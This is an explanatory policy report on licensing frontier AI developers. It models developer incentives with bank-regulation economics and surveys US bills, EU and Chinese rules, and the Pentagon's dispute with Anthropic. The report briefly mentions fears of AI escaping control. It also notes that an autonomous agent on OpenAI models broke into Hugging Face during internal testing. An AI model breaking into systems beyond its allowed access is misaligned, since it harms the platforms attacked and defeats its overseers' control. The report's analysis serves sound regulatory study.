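# Licensing frontier AI developers and its effect on their caution

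## What a license for AI developers is, and what has been proposed

A license for AI developers would be government permission that a company must get before it trains, uses or releases an AI system above some level of capability. Banks, nuclear power plants and makers of new medicines already need similar licenses. The proposals are aimed at frontier AI developers, the companies whose systems are the most capable yet built or close to it. In the United States these are mainly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Since 2023, researchers, senators and at least one chief executive have called for such a license, mainly because they worry that a very capable system could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks on a large scale, or escape its developer's control.

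A license could lower those risks simply by letting officials catch and refuse dangerous systems. It could also change how developers behave before any official review, which is much harder to predict. A cautious developer gives up speed, revenue or capability to lower the chance of serious harm, for example by delaying a release for another month of tests. The possibility of losing its license gives a company a new reason to do this, but the company has less reason if it comes to treat official approval as a substitute for its own judgment.

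### What counts as a license

In the narrow sense that matters here, a license is permission from a public authority that a company must hold before it acts. The authority can attach conditions to the license, refuse it, suspend it or revoke it. People also use the word more loosely. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a system in which developers register with a government body, which then requires certain practices of them, but plenty of ordinary regulation fits that description.

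A license differs from almost any other rule in that, if officials do nothing, the developer cannot release the model (or train it, depending on what the license covers).

Registration requires a company to tell the government who it is and what it is doing, and officials cannot reject a complete form. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish its test results, but the developer may still release the model if the results are alarming. In an audit, an outside assessor judges whether the developer meets a required standard. An audit comes close to a license only where the law requires a good report before release. Under liability, a court makes the developer pay people it has already harmed, but the developer needs no permission to release the model.

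The stop order is the easiest to confuse with a license, because both let the government block an AI system. A stop order halts something that is otherwise legal, and the official who wants to issue it has to show that the system is dangerous, usually with less information than the developer has and often in a hurry. Under licensing, the developer has to show that its system is safe enough, perhaps with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low.

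### Why developers may take too little care on their own

The usual argument for regulating frontier AI developers comes from economics. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions it briefly in a line about "negative externalities", meaning harms to people who had no part in the decision.

Suppose a developer spends *x* on care. The chance of a disaster is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, and the disaster would do harm *H*. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*H* is as small as possible. A developer that considers only its own costs minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *L* is the part of the loss it would bear. *L* is smaller than *H* for two reasons. First, some victims will never sue, cannot trace the harm to a particular model, or will find that a court blames the criminal who misused it. Second, a company can only pay out what it owns. If the developer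 is held liable for a share *s* of the harm and has assets *A*, then *L* is the smaller of *sH* and *A*.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, its chance starts at 10%, and each extra billion dollars spent on care cuts the remaining chance by about 63% (*p*(*x*) = 0.1*e*^(−*x*), with *x* in billions). It would be best for society if the developer spent about $4.6 billion, which would lower the chance to 0.1%. A developer with $50 billion to lose would stop at about $1.6 billion, even if it calculates correctly, and leave the chance at 2%, which is twenty times higher.

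Even if the courts hold the developer liable for all the harm, so that *s* is 1, this company spends the same $1.6 billion whether the disaster would cost $50 billion or $1 trillion, because it cannot lose more than its assets. Its incentive is therefore weakest, relative to the harm, when the harm is greatest. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Stricter liability does not fully solve it, because raising *s* has no effect once the damages owed exceed the company's assets, *A*.

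In a disaster, developers lose more than the damages they pay. Customers leave, staff quit, governments become hostile, and in the worst scenarios the executives die along with everyone else. All of these losses add to *L*. The cap also matters much less for a company the size of Google's parent than for a young firm living on investors' money. These points narrow the gap between the developer's loss and society's but don't close it, because even an executive who fears for their own life is counting only that life, or their family's, out of billions. Competition, however, discourages caution, because a developer that pauses may lose the market to one that does not.

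A license can require precautions before any harm occurs, so it isn't limited by what a company could pay afterward. A company that could never pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe can still pay for better security this year. But officials then have to know which precautions are worth requiring, and the developer nearly always knows more than they do. Smith concedes that expertise in machine learning sits in industry and universities, and that the federal government lacks it. The case for licensing is therefore strong where possible harm far exceeds what a company can pay, and weak where officials cannot tell good precautions from bad ones. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, and much of the disagreement about licensing is over which matters more.

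### The choices a licensing law has to make

Lawmakers have to decide whether to license the company or the model. A bank charter covers a company and everything it does, while a drug approval covers one product. If officials revoke a company's license, its whole business stops, but if they refuse to license one model, the developer can still sell its others.

Licensing laws can also differ in the stage of development they cover. Smith divides the making of a frontier system into assembling a large computing cluster, training the model and deploying it to users, and argues that a law could require a license at any or all of these stages. If all three required one, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model and another to release it. A simpler law could require a single license at release and make it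 depend on how safely the developer had trained the model. Smith objects to rules that cover only release because a rival state could steal a model from a poorly secured cluster before anyone had applied to release it.

A company can use a finished model on its own projects for months without offering it to anyone, and a license that applied only at release would not cover the model during that time. In July 2026, for example, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

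The trigger is the point at which a developer needs a license. Most proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP). Developers know this number before training starts, but it tracks danger only roughly. Anderljung and colleagues point out that better data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model. A capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which new duties begin, is more closely related to the dangers people fear, but ability can be measured only once there is a model to test. Smith, writing in January 2024, called the science of such testing immature and noted that developers were still finding new abilities in their models after release. Some laws add a minimum level of revenue or spending, which exempts small firms but has little to do with danger. Developers can also adjust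 their behavior around any of these thresholds, which is a separate problem.

Smith would require license holders to protect their models against theft, test them at intervals during training and again before release, and monitor them for misuse afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues suggest some stricter conditions for the future, such as requiring developers to avoid large jumps in capability from one generation to the next. Sanctions range from daily fines to loss of the license to prison. Their size matters as much as their kind, since a fine of ten thousand dollars a day is negligible for a company that spends billions.

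Smith also warns that overly broad requirements could entrench the few companies able to meet them, or halt useful work without improving safety. A slow agency would be of little use in a field that moves this fast, whether Congress put it inside the Commerce Department, gave the job to the Energy Department with its national laboratories, or created a new body.

### The first proposals, 2023 and after

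The idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed a license in the full sense, which a new agency would require for any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke if a company broke safety standards. But two years later, he argued before the Senate Commerce Committee against requiring developers to get government approval before release.

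Anderljung and colleagues published their paper in July 2023. Its 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper carries a note that no author necessarily endorsed all of it. They were more tentative than Altman had been. They wanted standards for safe development, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. The mildest option they gave for compliance was voluntary certification, which they thought probably insufficient without government backing. They also considered a supervisory authority that could find and punish violations, and government licensing of the deployment of frontier models and "potentially the development" of them too. They did not settle on one option, and they admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to put into law.

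That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further. They published a short framework in which an independent oversight body would license companies that build advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Smith cites it as a sign of support from both parties. The framework was an outline and never became law.

The most detailed scheme is in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI. It would turn the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body the government set up in 2023, into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of license. Developers would need a training license for any model above 10^25 FLOP and would have to submit risk management plans, including shutdown procedures. Cloud providers and data centers would need a compute license above 10^17 FLOP per second and would have to track their hardware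 and know their customers. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application license and would have to declare the product's purpose. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one already licensed.

The compute threshold for licensing data centers is low relative to the one for training runs. A data center running constantly at 10^17 FLOP per second would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Such a facility is small by today's standards, since about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, widely used in 2023, would reach that speed at the precision common in training. The compute license would therefore cover many sites that could not train a frontier model alone in any useful time. This may be deliberate, since a developer could otherwise split one training run across many small sites, but it would make the licensing system much larger than the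 training threshold suggests.

ControlAI's scheme leaves less to the developer's own judgment than any other described here. It would ban developers from building systems, at any model size, that surpass humans in general tasks or that improve other AI systems. A board of experts could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

### The FRONTIER Act

None of this is law in the United States. The most developed bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning, and sorts their developers into tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

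| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
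| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

Under the registration clause, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current statement on file and a paid fee. That requirement resembles a license, but the text gives officials no power to reject a statement because a model is unsafe. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details. The penalty for failing to file the statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1% of what the smallest company classed as a large developer would spend on AI development.

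Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the assessors, or "independent verification organizations", rather than the developers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests it intends to use. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license on certain findings, for example if models the assessor had verified fell short and the assessor had not warned of it.

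These assessors would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is fairly permissive, since a model with enormous expected benefits may carry a good deal of risk and still pass. A bad report also does not keep a model off the market. The developer has 14 days to describe its planned fixes, the assessor then has a week to give an opinion on them, and the developer must report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original assessment. That part of the bill does not forbid the developer to release the model in the meantime.

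Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a stop order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain autonomous crimes or loss of control. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, before making a full finding. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully would face up to ten years in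 prison.

These powers are strong, and they go further than a license for release alone would because they also cover training and internal use. But a developer can still proceed until someone in government notices a danger and can describe it in writing.

Under the bill, officials could raise the compute and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If better algorithms allow a developer to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. Section 8 would also be the only provision under which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to them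 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, after the government had lifted the restrictions. If the bill passed, officials could use export controls this way again only on grounds other than imminent catastrophic risk.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is reworking the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, to widen incident reporting and to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. The July version would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Stricter state laws would survive under Trahan's November outline, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*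 (2026) noted on 29 November that the full text was not yet out. None of the reported changes would require developers to get a license.

### The other bills in Washington

Anthropic has circulated a bill that is less like a license than the FRONTIER Act is. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Having to persuade a court would put a heavier burden on the government than the FRONTIER Act does. The harm thresholds, $1 billion or 50 people, are close to those in the FRONTIER Act.

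*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. The charge has some force, since the draft forbids every federal agency except Commerce to suspend a model. But the FRONTIER Act has an exclusivity clause too. The Secretary of Commerce could act alone under that act but would need a judge under Anthropic's draft. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the aim was to let Commerce ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, based on an evaluator's assessment, and promised changes to the part on state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after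 a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported on 20 October that the company would revise the draft.

The Senate's version is known only from accounts by people close to the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty on developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could also block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in court. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. This would be a license if developers had to supply that proof before every release and wait for an answer. The reports suggest instead that developers would supply it only if the secretary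 asked, which would make the proposal a stop order with an inspection power attached. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, but it would not require them to have a license. It would also let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. It applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, where the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million the year before. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It might well not have applied to that breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties.

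The proposed bill closest to a license is also the most drastic. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently forbid anyone to build AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and "model review processes" in place. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the plan on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The pause would work like a license in that nobody could proceed until officials acted. After the pause, the system would be a true license only if each model needed a favorable review. Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, is preparing a related bill. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions that it includes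 criminal penalties for employees who deploy "unauthorized" systems, which implies that someone would have to authorize them.

President Trump has preferred voluntary measures. In an order from early June 2026, he asked leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests and gave agencies up to 30 days with each model before release, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. Developers may decline, so this is not a license either. In September Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he would veto any new statute. Democrats won both chambers in November, but bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

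### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American bill's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale or order it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU system is registration rather than licensing, because a developer that has notified the Commission does not have to wait for approval.

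China comes closest to a working license, although its regulators do not use that word. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, which effectively includes most chatbots for the general public. In practice, officials examine the model before the public may use it and can send it back, so it cannot launch without their approval. Much of the examination concerns political and other forbidden content, and catastrophic risk is a smaller part of it. The requirement does not depend on capability, so a modest chatbot needs clearance if it is open to the public, while a far more powerful model that a company trains and keeps in-house falls outside the rules.

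## How the fear of losing a license restrains a developer

A company whose license lets it earn large profits for many years could lose all of them if one careless release led the state to revoke the license. That risk may make the company careful even where no official is looking. Economists developed this argument for banks. The same calculation applies fairly easily to AI developers, but the conditions that make the threat effective may not hold for them.

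### The basic condition

Suppose a developer earns a profit of *π* a year while it is cautious. By cutting a corner once, perhaps by releasing a model with half its safety tests unfinished, it could gain an extra *g*. If it does, it loses its license with probability *p*, and all its later profits go too. The company values a dollar next year at *δ* dollars today, where *δ* is somewhat below 1. Its license value *V*, the present value of the profits it expects from keeping the license, is then

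*V* = *δπ* + *δ*²*π* + *δ*³*π* + … = *δπ*/(1 − *δ*)

and it stays cautious when *g* is less than *pV*.

For example, a developer might earn $5 billion a year, with *δ* at 0.9, and be able to gain $2 billion by cutting the corner at a 10% risk of losing its license. If it expects the profits to continue forever, *V* is $45 billion and the expected loss is $4.5 billion, so caution is more profitable. If it expects only one more year of profit, *V* is $4.5 billion and the expected loss is $0.45 billion, so it cuts the corner. The danger to the public and the rule on revocation are the same in both cases. With these numbers, caution is more profitable only if the developer expects at least six more years of profit.

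The condition is the same whether the company can cut the corner once or every year, because a gamble that is bad this year will be just as bad next year.

The discount factor *δ* reflects both a company's impatience and the chance that it won't survive to collect future profits. If there is a 20% chance each year that a rival makes its products worthless, the effective *δ* falls to 0.72 and the expected loss falls to about $1.3 billion, which is no longer enough to restrain the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes fierce competition for market dominance as setting short-term pressure against long-term safety, and a lower *δ* is one way to model that conflict.

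Only profits that depend on the license count toward *V*. If the developer could still earn $3 billion a year without it, by selling older models or moving abroad, it risks only $2 billion a year and the expected loss is $1.8 billion, so it cuts the corner. For the same reason, the threat to revoke one model's license is much weaker than the threat to revoke the whole company's. The license for a model that newer ones will overtake within a year is worth about one year's profit.

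### Banks that can gamble

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) built the best-known version of this argument in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* to explain why banking crises became more frequent as governments deregulated finance. They study moral hazard, which is taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss.

In the model, a bank pays depositors a return of *r* and can lend the money in two ways. Prudent loans return *α* for certain. Gambling loans return *γ* with probability *θ* and a much smaller amount otherwise. Prudent loans have the higher average return, so gambling is worse for society as a whole. But *γ* is larger than *α*, and when the gamble fails, a deposit insurer repays the depositors. The regulator cannot observe the loans as the bank makes them, but at the end of each period it inspects the accounts and revokes the franchise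 of any bank that cannot repay its depositors in full.

Write *π*ₚ for the profit per period from prudent loans and *π*₉ for the average profit from gambling. The bank lends prudently as long as

*π*₉ − *π*ₚ ≤ (1 − *θ*) × *δπ*ₚ/(1 − *δ*)

The left side is the extra profit from gambling for one period. The right side is the chance that the gamble fails times the value of the future profits, which Hellmann and colleagues call franchise value. The developer's condition has the same form, with *g* on the left and *pV* on the right.

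Suppose, for illustration, that prudent loans earn 10%, while gambling loans earn 12% nine times out of ten and lose half the money the tenth time. If *δ* is 0.9, a bank with no capital of its own lends prudently when it pays depositors less than 8.2% and gambles when it pays more. Banks that compete for depositors bid this rate up, which reduces the profit from prudent lending and therefore the franchise value. In the model, every bank gambles if competition is strong enough.

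| In the bank model | For an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Prudent loans | Full testing, strong security, later release |
| Gambling loans | Earlier release or internal use with weaker precautions |
| The deposit insurer | Victims and governments, who bear harm the developer cannot pay for |
| Interest paid to depositors | Price cuts, and spending on chips and staff, to win customers |
| The bank's own capital | Money the developer would forfeit, such as a bond |
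| Franchise value | License value |

The banking model fits AI developers least well on detection. In the model, every failed gamble shows up in the bank's accounts, and the regulator always acts on it. But an AI developer that skimps on tests may have no accident for years, or the accident may happen at a customer's site, where nobody traces it back to the AI system. A prudent bank in the model also never fails, whereas a careful AI developer might still have an accident through bad luck.

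Capital requirements force banks to put their own money at risk, which makes them more careful. But capital is expensive, so the requirements also lower yearly profits and with them franchise value. Hellmann and colleagues show that for sufficiently patient banks the second effect is larger, so a higher requirement makes them more inclined to gamble.

Costly license conditions could do the same to an AI developer. If they took $3 billion a year from the company in the example, its expected loss from cutting the corner would fall from $4.5 billion to $1.8 billion, and it would start cutting corners that officials cannot see. The developer would still take the precautions that officials can check, so the conditions might still be worth having. A bond that the developer forfeits along with its license is a closer parallel to bank capital. If the bond is $10 billion and tying up the money costs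 5% a year, license value falls by $4.5 billion, but the bond adds $10 billion to what the company would lose, so caution increases. At a cost of 15% a year, license value falls by $13.5 billion, which is more than the bond adds, so caution decreases.

Hellmann and colleagues propose combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates. The ceiling protects the profits of prudent banks and limits how much gambling banks, which earn a higher margin on each deposit, can bid for deposits. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a price floor, which customers would pay for and which would presumably raise antitrust objections. Hellmann and colleagues also suggest limits on growth, since a gambling bank gains most by growing fast. These limits resemble the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues to make developers avoid large jumps in capability.

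Limits on entry also raise franchise value, but they leave banks free to bid for each other's depositors. If new banks can enter cheaply and erode profits, the government can charge a license fee to keep them out. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses a market entry fee for a different purpose. In its model, an AI license caps the price a provider may charge, and the cap depends on the evidence about the provider's system. The regulator designs the licenses so that a noncompliant provider cannot expect to earn back its fee from any of them, and so stays out of the market. This deters the provider before it has a license to lose.

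### Weak detection

The probability *p* is the chance that officials discover the breach multiplied by the chance that they then revoke the license. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar condition for a company under data-protection law. Compliance costs the company 100 million rupees a year, while a penalty and the damage to its reputation would cost 3.5 billion. The company complies as long as the joint chance of a breach and a sanction is above about 3%. Because the penalties are already large compared with the cost of complying, the paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations is what matters.

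A *p* of only 4.4% would keep the AI developer in the example cautious. If officials revoked the license in one of every four cases they discovered, they would have to discover about 18% of breaches. This could be hard because the developer holds most of the evidence. Officials may not know that it is using an unreleased model on its own projects, or that a team dropped a test after a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information, so that nobody has to rely on companies "grading their own homework". Without such access, officials would depend on whistleblowers and on accidents too big to hide.

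Officials also cannot make up for poor detection by increasing the penalty, as they could with a fine, because revocation takes away only the value of the license.

### Threats that officials may not carry out

A developer may also doubt that officials would revoke its license even if they had proof of a violation. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces may depend on its models by then, and revocation would hurt them too.

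*Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) studies this problem in a model with two banks. If one fails, the other can buy it and run its loans well, so the regulator doesn't rescue it. If both fail, the only buyers left are outsiders who would run the loans badly, so the regulator prefers a rescue. Knowing this, the banks lend to the same industry so that if they fail, they fail together. When the banks differ in size, the small one has more reason to copy the large one, because it is unlikely to be able to buy the large one and gains more from a joint rescue.

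Developers could copy each other's carelessness for the same reason. For example, a developer that cuts a corner alone might face a 10% chance of losing its license, but only a 2% chance if all its rivals do it too, because officials won't shut down the whole industry. If cutting the corner gains it $2 billion, a developer acting alone would stay cautious, because it would expect to lose $4.5 billion. If everyone cuts the corner, each developer's expected loss is only $0.9 billion, which is less than the gain. The industry could therefore become either cautious or careless under the same law, and a developer would have to guess what the others are doing.

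Officials held back in the case of HSBC, which admitted in 2012 to violating American money-laundering and sanctions laws. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found from internal Treasury records that Justice Department leaders had overruled a recommendation to prosecute because they feared serious consequences for the financial system. The committee did not officially adopt the report. HSBC instead agreed to about $1.92 billion in penalties and a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. According to IBTimes UK, a conviction could have led the bank to lose its American banking charter. That possibility may have protected the bank by making officials more reluctant to seek a conviction.

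The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 suggests that the threat of losing a license may restrain a developer less when a government relies on its models. The dispute involved a customer's ban, not a license, but it shows how hard it can be for a government to give up a frontier model. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change, and quoted a contractor's estimate that certifying replacement systems could take 12 to 18 months. A memo of 6 March, which Mint's *‘Extraordinary circumstances’* describes, allowed exemptions for critical work with no viable alternative.

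When the deadline passed at the end of August, the department was still using the models, including in operations against Iran. It did not say it had stopped until October, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. By then it had signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. This fits Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, in which officials can close one firm if others can take over its work. The episode provides little evidence about whether officials would act against all the leading developers at once.

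Courts can also weaken the threat. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 27 August district judge Rita Lin blocked the government's wider measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026). It is also unclear how much the sanction cost Anthropic. The company's lawyer told a court that the government's actions put hundreds of millions or billions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk, but *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (Prospect, 2026) judged that the company's stand had probably won it some new customers.

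Anthropic was also resisting pressure to loosen its safeguards, so the government penalized a company for being more restrictive than officials wanted. The threat of revocation restrains a developer only if caution makes it more likely to keep its license. If there is a 10% chance each year that officials withdraw the license for reasons unrelated to safety, the expected loss from cutting the corner in the example falls from $4.5 billion to $2.1 billion, barely more than the gain.

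### Firms with little left to lose

A license is worth little to a company close to bankruptcy, because the company doesn't expect to be around to collect the profits. But its incentive to be careful can be even weaker than that low value suggests. Suppose a struggling developer has a 20% chance of survival if it finishes its tests and a 40% chance if it releases its model early. Early release also carries a 10% risk of losing the license, so its chance of keeping the business is 36%. Releasing early is still the better bet, however much the license is worth. Officials would have to revoke the license more than half the time to deter early release, and making the license more valuable would increase the temptation.

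Banking economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, quote other economists who describe it as typical of banks in financial distress. Their own evidence, published in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020), mostly contradicts that view. They examined American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, and counted a bank as distressed in any quarter when it ranked in the worst tenth on both its ratio of equity to assets and a standard measure of its distance from default. Over the next year, these banks raised their equity ratio by an average of about 0.8 percentage points outside a crisis and by less during one. They cut dividends, closed branches and shrank their assets, and the observable measures of risk fell. Even the banks that later failed had been shrinking, although their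 losses left them with more debt relative to their equity.

So desperate firms do not always gamble. But these findings are averages, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that some distressed banks may have gambled, or that banks might have cut risk further without the safety net. Distressed banks also have supervisors who can restrict or close them, which Ben-David and colleagues consider one of the factors that limit moral hazard. A failing AI developer under a new and understaffed agency might be much freer to gamble.

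### Prizes and catastrophes too large for the license

Even if revocation were certain, the developer in the example would lose no more than $45 billion. If it thought that being the first to build a much more powerful system was worth $500 billion, no amount of inspection would make the threat of losing its license enough to deter it. It might also expect that having such a system would put it in a good position to negotiate over the license afterwards.

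The threat of losing a license adds no deterrent against a disaster that would destroy the company, because the owners would lose their future profits with or without a licensing law. The threat can therefore deter only breaches that the company would otherwise survive.

License value can still help somewhat in these cases by giving the company more to lose. If the earlier developer, with $50 billion to lose from a trillion-dollar disaster, also had a license worth $45 billion, it would spend about $2.3 billion on care instead of $1.6 billion, and the chance of disaster would fall from 2% to about 1%. Halving the risk is worth a lot, but the best level for society is 0.1%.

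Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, considers developers judgment-proof to an extent, and expects that raising the limit on their liability far above about $200 billion would reduce their activity without making them more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. Both could be right, since a company that can pay for a $10 billion accident may be far from able to pay for a trillion-dollar one. Trout adds that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risks. Such a company would underestimate its own chance of an accident, so the fear of losing even a valuable license would restrain it less than the formula suggests.

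The strongest reason to threaten revocation is that minor license violations and catastrophes often have the same causes. A developer that secures its models properly because it fears an inspection also makes them harder for a hostile state to steal. The threat has this effect only if officials act on weak security before a theft occurs.

### Revoking for a breach, for an accident, or by degrees

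If a law allows officials to revoke a license when a developer breaks a rule, they can act on a skipped test or an unsecured server before anyone gets hurt. This works only if officials can detect the breach and the rules require the right precautions. Such a law gives a developer no reason to take useful precautions that the rules leave out.

Revoking licenses after accidents, as in the bank model, avoids both problems because officials only need to observe the harm. But a careful developer can have accidents too, so its restraint depends on how much cutting the corner raises the chance of one. If that chance rises from 2% to 12% a year, the expected loss in the example is about $3.8 billion, which is enough to deter the developer. For a rare disaster, the chance might rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. That is five times the risk, but the expected loss is less than $0.2 billion, a tenth of the gain.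 A developer that could lose its license over any accident would also have good reason to hide the small ones, which are the ones officials most need to hear about.

Graduated penalties start with fines, limits on new releases or a temporary suspension, and end with revocation. Their main advantage is that officials are more likely to use them. Suppose officials discover 40% of breaches but are willing to revoke the license in only one of every twenty cases they discover. The developer's expected loss from a breach is $0.9 billion, too little to deter a $2 billion gain. Suspending the company for a year in the other nineteen cases would add about $1.7 billion, making the expected loss larger than the gain. The risk is that officials never go beyond the lower steps, and a fine smaller than the profit from a breach won't deter it.

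Licenses that expire can also make the threat of revocation easier to carry out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes AI hardware that would need a cryptographic license, in effect a digital key, to perform a very large training run. If the license lasted only a limited time, an authority could revoke it by not renewing it. Officials would not have to shut anything down by force, but they would still face the same pressure from hospitals and generals, and might come to renew licenses as a formality.

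### What changes as models become more capable

A capability-dependent license, which applies or becomes stricter only above some threshold, covers the companies with the most valuable models. These companies have more to lose if their license is revoked, but they can also gain more by cutting corners. Whether they become more cautious depends on whether the potential loss or the potential gain grows faster as models become more valuable.

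A license could quickly become more valuable, because better models earn more and fewer companies may be able to build them. Expected growth in profits also raises the license's value today. If the developer in the example expected its profits to rise by 5% a year, its license would be worth $86 billion instead of $45 billion, and it would have more reason to be cautious now.

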